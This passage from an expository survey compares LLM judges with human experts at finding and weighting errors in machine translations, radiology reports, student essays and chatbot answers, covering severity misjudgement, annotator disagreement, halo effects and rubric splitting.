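| ORBIT-SC on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.517 |

Each matching rule ranks the three differently. Partial credit lowers the models' scores most because they tend to mark more text than the experts do, which reduces their precision. Some of the gaps are tiny, and GPT-5.4 may share tendencies with the models it was comparing, so we can't tell from any column whether the expert or the models did better. A claim that a model has "reached expert level" at marking errors means little without the matching rule.

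### Finding an error and judging its severity

ORBIT-MC's longer list of errors did not make its scores more accurate. When the researchers used MQM totals calculated from the marks to decide which of two translations was better, ORBIT-MC agreed with the reference experts on 69% of pairs, while the third expert agreed with them on 75%. Misjudged severity may be part of the reason.

In the recall figures above, a major error counts as found even if the evaluator called it trivial. Popov and colleagues therefore recalculated recall, counting only marks that the evaluator had rated 3 or higher, which still allows the rating to be off by one level. The last column below gives the share of found errors that the stricter count excludes.

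| Evaluator | Major errors marked at all | Major errors marked 3 or higher | Found but rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65% | 54% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 57% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 53% | 27% |

Popov and colleagues conclude that finding an error and rating its severity are partly independent abilities, and that rating severity is hard for trained people too. GPT-4.1, for example, marked more of the major errors than the expert did, but gave slightly fewer of them a suitable severity. Some of the low ratings may be for a different, smaller error in the same place, since a match requires only one shared character.

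An error that the evaluator marks but underrates is still partly masked. If the evaluator gives a major error a severity rating of 2, the MQM penalty is 1 instead of 5, so the score drops by only a fifth of what it should.

Most of the disagreement about major errors in Metzger (2026), *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, is also about severity. Three language models translated passages of the Buddhist canon from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled whole passages, by majority vote, as valid or as containing a minor or major error. The panel had an existing English translation for reference, as did Metzger, who has formal training in Pali and labelled 500 of the passages.

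The panel gave a "major" label to 85 of the 91 passages in which Metzger found a major error, a recall of 93.4%. It used that label 117 times in all, so its precision was 72.6%. The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| Metzger's label | Panel: valid | Panel: minor error | Panel: major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (310) | 208 | 96 | 6 |
| Minor error (99) | 4 | 69 | 26 |
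| Major error (91) | 1 | 5 | 85 |

The panel passed only one of the 91 passages as valid. Of its 32 wrong "major" labels, 26 were on passages where Metzger also saw an error but thought it minor. But this sensitivity also led the panel to object to a third of the passages that Metzger considered valid, usually by reporting a minor error.

The same models also gave each translation a single score from 0 to 100, this time without the existing English translation. In 111 passages, at least one model gave a score of 60 or lower. That is close to the panel's 117 "major" labels, but these passages included only 76% of Metzger's major errors, compared with 93% for the panel's labels. Asking directly about errors therefore seems to have revealed some that the overall scores hid, though the missing translation could also explain the difference.

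The panel's recall is not comparable with ORBIT's because the panel labelled whole passages, and nobody checked whether the panel and Metzger meant the same error. The percentages also depend on one person's judgement, and they do not apply to the canon as a whole because Metzger chose the 500 passages partly by the panel's labels and the models' scores.

### How good the human marks are

All of these tests treat a human's marks as correct. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked some human marks as well as marks made by six models, all now old. The models had marked errors in short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts, and had marked propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers examined 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% correct. They then examined 108 marks made on the texts written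 from data by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and judged 45.3% correct.

The two percentages cover different mixtures of tasks, so they do not show that the models were better. The researchers left translation out because they did not know most of the languages. Only one researcher judged each mark. Some of the other human marks had a basis. Of the 108, 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong type, and 31 were incorrect.

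The model marks that the researchers judged correct shared only 24% of their characters with human marks of the same type, or 51% with human marks of any type. This is a more serious problem for tests of recall and precision, because a test against the crowdworkers' marks would have counted much of the models' correct work as false alarms.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had similar trouble with short advertisements for hotels. They paid 124 crowdworkers to mark anything that the hotel's description did not support, with two people checking each advertisement. Agreement between the two sets of marks was an F1 of about 0.2 for longer descriptions and 0.1 for shorter ones. Ignoring the type of error raised these to about 0.34 and 0.28. Experts at the company then reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 of them were not errors.

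Carelessness explains part of this. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed both attention checks. One check was an advertisement for a hotel in Dubai that promised views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that people who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported.

But careful experts also differ. In the ORBIT study, professional linguists found only 47% of each other's errors and 65% of the major ones. Freitag and colleagues gave six professional translators similar amounts of Chinese–English text. The strictest deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment, and the most lenient 3.50.

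Some disagreements are about what counts as an error. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied exam questions machine-translated from English into nine languages. One English question had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeated the mistake. An annotator would mark this when judging the German text as a reader, but not when judging only how well it translates the English. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors that professionals had marked in these questions. Thellmann and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to such differences of judgement and partly to disagreement about where an error begins and ends.

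Whether a human would detect an error is therefore a matter of degree. A score clearly masks an error if it doesn't reflect one that nearly every expert catches. But if only one expert in four catches the error, a score that misses it has done no worse than most experts. Similarly, an evaluator that misses a third of the major errors one expert marked is doing what we would expect of another expert, so any detection rate should be compared with a human rate on the same texts.

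### Pooling and reviewing the marks

Combining several people's marks brings the reference closer to a complete list of errors. Suppose a text has ten real errors, and each reader notices each error with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, and marks nothing falsely. A perfect evaluator would mark all ten. If its marks were checked against one reader's, its precision would average 60%, because the reader would miss four errors on average. Against the pooled marks of two readers, it would average 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and against three, 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

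Pooling helps less than this in practice because real readers tend to miss the same difficult errors. Pooling also collects every reader's false marks. Pooling the hotel annotations would have produced a longer list of marks, most of them false, so someone also has to review the marks.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in news translations, then had either the same person or a colleague review the marks and delete, change or add to them. People who reviewed their own work deleted about 10% of their marks but added 30% to 41% more, so most of the benefit came from finding errors they had missed. Colleagues deleted 21% to 25% and added 55% to 59%.

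Agreement between separate annotators also improved modestly. For Chinese–English, character-level F1 rose from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37 when both sets of annotations had been reviewed. Higher agreement does not prove that the marks are more accurate, but the annotators had not seen each other's work, so they could not have copied it.

The researchers also planted false marks to see whether reviewers would remove them. On average, reviewers left 13% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one reviewer left 79%. Reviewers may accept a mark because it is already there.

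Popov and colleagues had experts annotate 600 translations on their own, then showed them ORBIT-MC's report, and the experts' marks rose from 5.6 to 7.0 per translation. Some of the added marks may be real errors that the experts had overlooked, and others may be suggestions that they accepted too readily, but the study did not check. Either way, experts may accept an error that a model points out even though they would not have found it alone. Testers who want to measure error masking should collect the human marks first and use the model's marks only in a later review.

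## Radiology reports: counting errors and judging their gravity

After reading a scan, a radiologist writes a report that other doctors use to decide on treatment. To test software that writes such reports, researchers compare each generated report with one that a radiologist wrote for the same scan. The evaluator has to find the clinically significant errors, those that could change a diagnosis or treatment. A widely used scheme has six error types: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist's report doesn't make, and a missed change since an earlier scan.

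Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no left pleural effusion", which means that there is no excess fluid around the left lung. Two generated reports might put it like this:

| Generated sentence | Words shared with the radiologist's six | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a left pleural effusion." | 5 | Reversed |
| "No fluid around the left lung." | 2 | Unchanged |

In a radiology report, a changed negation could lead to a needless procedure, while a rephrased sentence makes no difference to the patient. A word-overlap metric would still score the changed negation higher.

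Newer evaluators can usually detect this error in a single sentence. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, flagged 92% of the sentences that wrongly denied a finding. In a whole report, an evaluator also has to count the errors and decide which ones matter.

### Right on average, wrong at both ends

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with experts on two collections of reports. RadEval has 148 chest X-ray studies with three generated reports each, and experts counted the errors of each type. RaTE-Eval covers nine kinds of imaging, but its experts gave each report only an overall grade from 0 to 5. Most judges used one of two prompts. With GREEN, the model counts the errors of each type, and a score is calculated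 from the counts. With VERT, the researchers' own prompt, the model also gives an overall score.

On RadEval, most combinations of model and prompt overcounted significant errors when the experts had marked fewer than six and undercounted them when the experts had marked more. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this too. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, came closest to the experts' counts.

An average can hide a judge's tendency to overcount errors in good reports and undercount them in bad ones. Suppose experts find 2, 4, 8 and 10 errors in four reports, and a judge finds 4, 5, 7 and 8. Both average 6, and both rank the reports in the same order. But the judge counts twice as many errors as the experts in the best report and misses at least two in the worst.

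Part of the pattern on RadEval may come from the experts' counts, which are also imperfect. The experts will have marked too many errors in some of the reports with the highest counts and too few in some of those with the lowest. Even a perfect judge would therefore seem to undercount errors in the first group and overcount them in the second.

Report length can also produce some agreement, because a report with more findings has more chances to be wrong. Huang and colleagues added up the findings in each pair of reports without checking whether they were correct. On the full RadEval collection of 624 generated reports, this total had a correlation of 0.26 with the experts' error counts, compared with 0.18 for GREEN's score. (These are Kendall correlations, which compare how often two measures rank any two items in the same order with how often they rank them in opposite orders.) Jev's correlation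 was 0.40, so its judgments added something beyond length.

### Missed findings and false findings

An error total can be correct even if it counts the wrong errors, as in the translated ferry notice, so Bologna and colleagues tested the two most common error types separately. They had GPT-4.1 insert one, two or three errors of a single type into RaTE-Eval's reference reports and leave the rest of the text unchanged. For a false finding, it might add a 1.5 cm lesion to the description of a normal liver. Because the number of inserted errors is known, imperfect expert counts can't distort this test.

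The judges found most of the false findings, but they all undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correlation between the planted and reported counts was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings, depending on the prompt, and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones.

Missing findings may be harder to catch because they don't appear in the generated report. A judge can catch a false finding by checking each statement in the generated report against the radiologist's report, but to catch an omission it has to check the radiologist's findings against the generated report. Jev's evaluator explicitly does both checks. The GREEN prompt may not help either, because it covers missing findings but also includes the instruction to "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." Taken literally, that instruction would rule out false findings as well,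 so it can't by itself explain the gap.

The gap did not appear with natural errors. On RadEval, the judges' counts correlated with the experts' at 0.52 to 0.59 for both false and missing findings. Planted false findings may be easy to spot in a report that otherwise matches the reference word for word. Correlations on RadEval were lower, at 0.26 to 0.47, for the other four error types, which are rarer.

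Single scores for whole reports are much less informative about omissions. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, planting up to seven errors per version. Two radiologists read every version and logged the errors they found. This table shows how well each evaluator's overall result followed the radiologists' counts of two error types. RadMatch is the researchers' own evaluator, and CRIMSON and RadFact are other LLM-based ones.

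| Evaluator | False findings | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| CRIMSON | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| RadFact | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GREEN | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| The other radiologist's count of the same type | 0.82 | 0.66 |

This doesn't prove that the evaluators overlooked the omissions. False findings made up 57% of the logged errors and missed findings only 9%, so any total mostly reflects false findings. RadMatch also lists each error, so someone could count the omissions. But anyone who chose between report writers by these totals would learn almost nothing about which one leaves findings out.

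### Grave errors and harmless changes

An evaluator can find every difference between two reports and still be of little use if it can't tell which ones matter. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark to test this, made up of 400 pairs of chest X-ray texts, each with an original and a rewritten version. In 200 pairs the rewrite contains a clinically significant error, and in the other 200 only a harmless variation. Both halves cover the same twelve aspects of a report, such as location, severity, negation and size. For example, changing the reported size of a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm is a grave error, while changing the reported height of a breathing tube above the point where the windpipe divides from 1 cm to 0.9 cm is harmless. Clinicians checked all the pairs.

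GREEN gave the rewrites with grave errors an average of 74.3 out of 100 and the harmless rewrites 74.8. Some word-overlap metrics did far worse, with BLEU giving 78 to the grave errors and 42 to the harmless rewrites. The design exaggerates BLEU's failure, though. The researchers kept plenty of unchanged text around the grave errors but often cut it around the harmless rewrites, so a reworded phrase could make up most of the text that BLEU compared.

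Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, used the same pairs to test eight LLM judges that label each difference instead of giving a score. The labels are critical, significant and insignificant, and one critical or significant label is enough for the whole rewrite to count as gravely wrong. The researchers report two results:

- **Discrimination** is the share of the 200 grave pairs that the judge classifies as grave.
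- **Robustness** is the share of the 200 harmless pairs that it classifies as harmless.

In the one-pass setting, the judge lists the differences and labels their severity in a single answer. In the two-pass setting, it first lists the differences and assigns each to one of the twelve aspects. It then rates the severity of each difference separately, using criteria written for that aspect.

| Judge | One pass: discrimination | One pass: robustness | Two passes: discrimination | Two passes: robustness |
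|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84% | 98% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 57.5% | 65% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100% | 23% | 96% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8% | 95.5% | 9% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49% | 9% | 67% | 67.5% |

With one pass, seven of the eight judges caught over 90% of the grave errors, but most also treated a large share of the harmless variations as grave. Hulu-Med-32B caught every grave error and raised a false alarm on about three quarters of the harmless pairs. Lu and colleagues call this discrimination bias.

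The second pass helped some judges and hurt others. We can calculate $d'$, the measure of separation used above for the chatbot answers, if we treat every harmless pair that a judge got wrong as a false alarm. For GPT-5.1, $d'$ is about 2.0 with one pass and 2.2 with two. The second pass mostly raised GPT-5.1's threshold for calling a difference grave, and hardly improved its ability to tell grave differences from harmless ones. With a better threshold, it could have classified about 84% of each kind correctly in a single pass. Qwen3-8B has a $d'$ of only about 0.4 with either one pass or two, so no threshold would make it classify both kinds well.

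Something other than oversensitivity may explain some of the low robustness figures. The published rule gives no verdict when a judge lists no differences, and Lu and colleagues mention that LingShu-32B and Gemini 3 Pro left many differences unclassified in the two-pass setting. Oversensitivity also doesn't easily explain MedGemma-4B's one-pass results, since the model did badly on the grave pairs too.

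Some of the labels are debatable. The benchmark treats the change from "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present" as harmless, but a judge could reasonably object to it. The judges did better on 50 simpler pairs from another collection, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes with one pass and Qwen3-8B's robustness was 76%.

### Confusing the types

The judges also had to classify each difference by the aspect of the report it concerned, and they overused a few broad categories: description, location, severity and change over time. With two passes, GPT-5.1 assigned 113 cases to description and Qwen3-Max assigned 99 to location, although only 60 belonged in each. The judges seldom recognised differences that concerned terminology, expressions of uncertainty, typing errors, style or the kind of scan.

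These confusions could produce false alarms. If a judge labels a change of style as a change of description, the second pass will apply the criteria for descriptions, and harmless rewording may then look like a different clinical finding. The researchers did not test whether this happened, but if it did, it would help explain why the extra step did not reliably fix the problem.

Training worked better. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 4,000 new pairs, half grave and half harmless, and trained the two smallest judges on them. MedGemma-4B's one-pass discrimination rose from 49% to 75.5%, and its robustness from 9% to 80%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Claude had derived its instructions for writing the pairs from the benchmark's own test examples.

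### Too many warnings

An evaluator that flags everything masks grave errors among trivial ones. Suppose 5 in 100 generated reports contain a grave error and the other 95 differ from the radiologist's only in harmless ways. At its one-pass rates, GPT-5.1 would flag all or nearly all of the five, along with about 55 of the harmless reports. Someone would have to read about 60 reports to find the five bad ones. A plain error count also masks grave errors, because a report whose only error is a missed collapsed lung would score better than one with four harmless rewordings.

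One answer is to weight errors by severity, as MQM does for translations. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz et al., 2026) gives a finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is only worth recording, and 0 if it is expected or benign. The weight depends on the patient. Calcium deposits in the aorta are normal at age 75 and have a weight of 0, but at 25 they may need follow-up. On four sets of 50 chest X-ray reports, the weighted counts correlated with radiologists' counts of significant errors at 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the unweighted counts.

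Weighting errors by severity only helps if the judge assigns the severities correctly, so a test has to check each error's type and severity as well as the total. Corbière and colleagues ran such a test on RadMatch, with the open model Gemma 4 31B as its judge. Three radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 pairs of reports and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. But of the 100 errors it had called significant, they downgraded 25, 21 of them to insignificant. They upgraded only 10 of its other decisions. A judge that finds real errors may therefore still overstate their severity.

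Radiologists disagree about severity too. On the rewritten CT reports, the correlation between two radiologists' counts was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. Every error Claude planted was meant to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant. Planted errors in other tests may also be less serious than intended. In the test on RaTE-Eval, for example, GPT-4.1 checked whether the planted errors were plausible but not how serious they were.

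This disagreement also makes it harder to test newer judges. When Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight different models, seven of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors. That is at least as high as the agreement between the radiologists, so a better judge of severity might not score higher until the radiologists agree on which errors are significant.

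## Student essays: whether separate scores are really separate

Scoring each quality separately, as MESA did for error types in meeting summaries, can reveal defects that a holistic score hides, but only if the judge's opinion of one quality does not influence its score for another. An essay that contradicts itself in fluent prose should get a high score for language and a low one for argument. If the fluent language raises the argument score from 2 to 4, the separate score masks the contradiction too.

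This influence is called the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that raters tended to judge a person as generally good or generally inferior and let that opinion affect their ratings of separate qualities. The effect can also lower scores, as when bad spelling reduces the score for a sound argument.

An experiment can detect halo directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes one in which a language model estimates one attribute of an asset, with or without a description of an unrelated attribute. There is a halo if a flattering description raises the estimate or an unflattering one lowers it. Halo is harder to identify in ordinary essay scores because they come without such a comparison.

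### Good writers are good at several things

A high correlation between a judge's scores for grammar and argument may be due to a halo effect. It may also arise because students who write grammatically tend to argue well.

In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had scored for overall quality and for ten separate aspects. They kept the 12 most consistent raters, corrected for differences in severity, and combined the scores. The combined overall scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the scores for complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. These aspects may be that closely related to overall quality in learners' writing, but the raters gave their overall score first, which could have influenced the other scores.

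The researchers then prompted language models separately for an overall score and for a score on one aspect. The table shows how well each kind of score correlated with the human scores for that aspect.

| Rater | Asked for | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | That aspect | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | Overall quality | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
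| Llama 3.1 70B | That aspect | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Overall quality | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| One human rater | That aspect | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| One human rater | Overall quality | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the human complexity scores better than its own complexity score did. A judge that always reported overall quality, whichever trait it was asked to score, could therefore do better on the usual correlation test than one that scored the trait itself. Llama's results showed the opposite for complexity and logicality, so this does not happen with every model.

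Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter test that compares the aspects within one essay. They put all the aspect scores on a common scale and looked for aspects that were unusually weak or strong for that writer. A general impression of the essay can't identify these, because it is the same for every aspect. They measured success with a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, on which flagging everything would score 12 out of 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 34 for weaknesses and 32 for strengths, while a single human rater averaged 31 and 35. GPT-4.1's separate scores therefore appear to contain some information about separate aspects, but the amount varies widely. GPT-4.1 scored 74 for identifying unusually strong complexity and only 16 for unusually weak willingness to communicate.

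### How a rater model isolates halo

A rater model offers another way to separate halo from real ability. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a standard one from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. The method has four steps:

1. Use all the raters' scores to estimate the quality of each essay, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion.
2. Predict every score from these estimates.
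3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the residual.
4. For each rater, correlate the residuals on one criterion with those on another, and average over all pairs of criteria.

The prediction comes from the formula

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of the score at level $k$, $\theta$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha$ is the judge's severity, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the criterion, $\rho$ allows for differences between repeated runs, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching level $k$ from the level below.

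Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for grammar and 120 for argument, but the judge gives 160 for both, so both residuals are +40. On the next essay, the judge gives 40 points less than predicted for both. If this continues, the residuals will correlate strongly, because the judge's opinion of each essay affects both scores. If a generous grammar score is as likely to come with a harsh argument score as with a generous one, the residuals will not correlate.

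The average residual correlation, or residual halo, is still an imperfect measure. The model makes only one quality estimate per essay, using all the raters' scores. If good prose impressed all the raters equally, the model would count their shared halo as essay quality and remove it from the residuals. Criteria that really overlap, such as grammar and vocabulary, could also leave correlated residuals without any halo.

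### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting any data. The audit used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Twelve LLM judges from four providers, including several versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, scored the Portuguese essays. Eleven scored the English essays, because one judge had become unavailable. Each judge scored each essay three times. For a Portuguese essay, it gave a score from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies in a single answer.

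On the Portuguese essays, the raw correlations between a judge's five scores averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The residual halo was much lower, averaging 0.26 and ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

To see whether 0.26 was high, Sunkavalli first compared it with the residual halo of trained people who had scored two of the English tasks. Their halo was close to zero on one task and 0.26 on the other, averaging 0.15. The judges exceeded this average by slightly more than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria, so Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, and fitted one model per task to all the scores.

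| English task | Two human raters | Judges, range | Judges, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human on either task, which reversed the first result. The humans' halo figures also rose sharply, although their scores had not changed, probably because the new model estimated an essay's quality from eleven judges and only two humans. When the humans rated an essay higher than the judges did, their residuals would tend to be positive on every trait. This looks like halo and would make the judges look better by comparison. Sunkavalli ran the check only after seeing the first result, and regards the question as unresolved. The audit provides no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained humans, but it does not show that they have less.

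The audit also tested whether scoring each competency in a separate call would reduce halo. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays this way. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test later. Lower halo does not guarantee better scores, since a judge that scored every competency at random would show no halo.

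*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* examined the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as they scored the SummEval news summaries on one quality per prompt. The researchers looked for features of that activity that were more common with good or with bad summaries, and found that each of the four qualities had its own set. SummEval's crowdworkers, by contrast, had rated the four qualities almost interchangeably.

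Gemma's scores did not always reflect that separation. Its fluency scores had an agreement of −0.42 with the experts' ratings, which is worse than chance, while a simple classifier that used 42 of Gemma's internal features reached 0.56. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on expert ratings of other summaries. The rubric may also have misled Gemma, because it asked for text without formatting problems and the SummEval summaries are all in lower case. Still, Gemma's internal features contained information about fluency that was missing from its scores.

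### Similar correlations, different marks

All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human totals for the Portuguese essays, from 0.47 to 0.56. Yet their average totals differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Here are seven of them:

| Judge | Correlation with human total | Average difference from human total | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 | 0.49 |
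| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 0.20 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation with the human totals, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's totals are 149 points lower on average. Correlation doesn't measure such differences in level, and it doesn't measure halo either. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same correlation with the human totals, although one has more than three times the residual halo of the other.

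Such differences matter when an exam has a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite would fail 56% of all essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Sunkavalli then corrected its average severity using 100 essays with human scores. After the correction, it wrongly failed only 10% of all essays, but it passed 16% that should have failed. Developers would have to repeat the correction whenever the model changes. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points.

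Severity, like GPT-4o's leniency with the Polish legal drafts, is more likely to mask errors if it varies with the quality of the text. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, as errors in the experts' counts may have done for the radiology reports. Sunkavalli therefore grouped the English essays by one human's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other human's. The pattern remained on two of the four tasks, disappeared on one and reversed on the other.

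### When the verdict departs from the criteria

A judge could score every criterion well and still give an overall verdict that does not follow from those scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests to chatbots. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Each judgment used a five-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The researchers fitted the formula

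$$o = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1 + \beta_2 f_2 + \beta_3 f_3 + \beta_4 f_4 + \beta_5 f_5 + \varepsilon,$$

where $o$ is the overall verdict, $f_1$ to $f_5$ are the criterion scores, and the $\beta$s are the fixed weights that best predict the verdict. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. If a judge simply averaged its five scores, $\varepsilon$ would always be zero. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever fitted better.

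On average, about 55% of the variance in the verdicts remained unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It was lower for the last two when they reasoned before answering. All four models are now old.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges don't follow their rubric, but some of the unexplained variance may have other causes. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter for the task at hand, whereas the formula uses the same weights for every task. A judge that followed this instruction by giving most weight to correctness on a maths question and to style on a poem would still fit the formula badly. Missing scores may also contribute. When the software could not find a score in the judge's answer, it recorded "no preference". This happened with 8% to 40%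 of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, depending on the setting, but with at most about 5% of QwQ-32B's, so missing scores probably explain little of QwQ-32B's result.

The opposite result would not have been reassuring either. A judge with a complete halo effect would give the same score on all five criteria and as the verdict, so the formula would explain the verdict fully. The formula tests whether the verdict follows from the criterion scores, but not whether those scores are accurate.

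Feuer and colleagues found signs of halo in the correlations between criteria, which were often above 0.93, and they interpret these as a failure to tell the criteria apart. But stronger chatbots tend to give answers that are more correct, more complete and better written, so the correlations are as ambiguous as those between essay scores. Also, if the criterion scores and the verdict all expressed one general impression, the criterion scores should have predicted the verdict well, and they did not.

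### When splitting does not help

For open-ended tasks, developers often have a judge assess each criterion in a separate call (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026). Another approach goes further and splits the text as well, so that the judge checks one claim at a time. Neither approach is always better than judging everything in one call.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested splitting by claim. The judges saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partially supported. Zhang compared three methods. One judged the whole answer against a rubric. The other two split by claim, either checking each claim in the candidate against the reference or checking whether the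 candidate covered each claim in the reference.

For ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only half of the answer key. Zhang also hand-labelled 60 answers from ASQA and two other collections. The table shows how often the judges matched each set of labels.

| Judge | ASQA: split candidate | ASQA: whole answer | ASQA: split reference | Hand labels, of 60: split candidate | Hand labels: whole answer | Hand labels: split reference |
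|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 85% | 98% | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 72% | 93% | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55% | 70% | 87% | 55 | 53 | 52 |

On ASQA, splitting the reference was the most accurate method, and judging the whole answer was more accurate than splitting the candidate answer. As with missed findings in radiology reports, a judge can catch an omission only by checking whether the answer includes what is in the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the candidate answer was at least as accurate as judging it whole.

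The order reversed with the hand labels. Zhang had accepted nine of the incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported because everything in them was true. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution but left out its passage through Congress. The winner therefore depends on whether an omission counts as an error. The results don't show that splitting the candidate is better, because the differences are only a few answers and one person wrote the labels.

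*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested splitting the rubric by criterion with much newer judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judged 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. The texts came from nine sets with human labels, including student essays, dialogues and medical answers. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), 16 showed that the two methods' accuracies were within five percentage points of each other, and seven were inconclusive.

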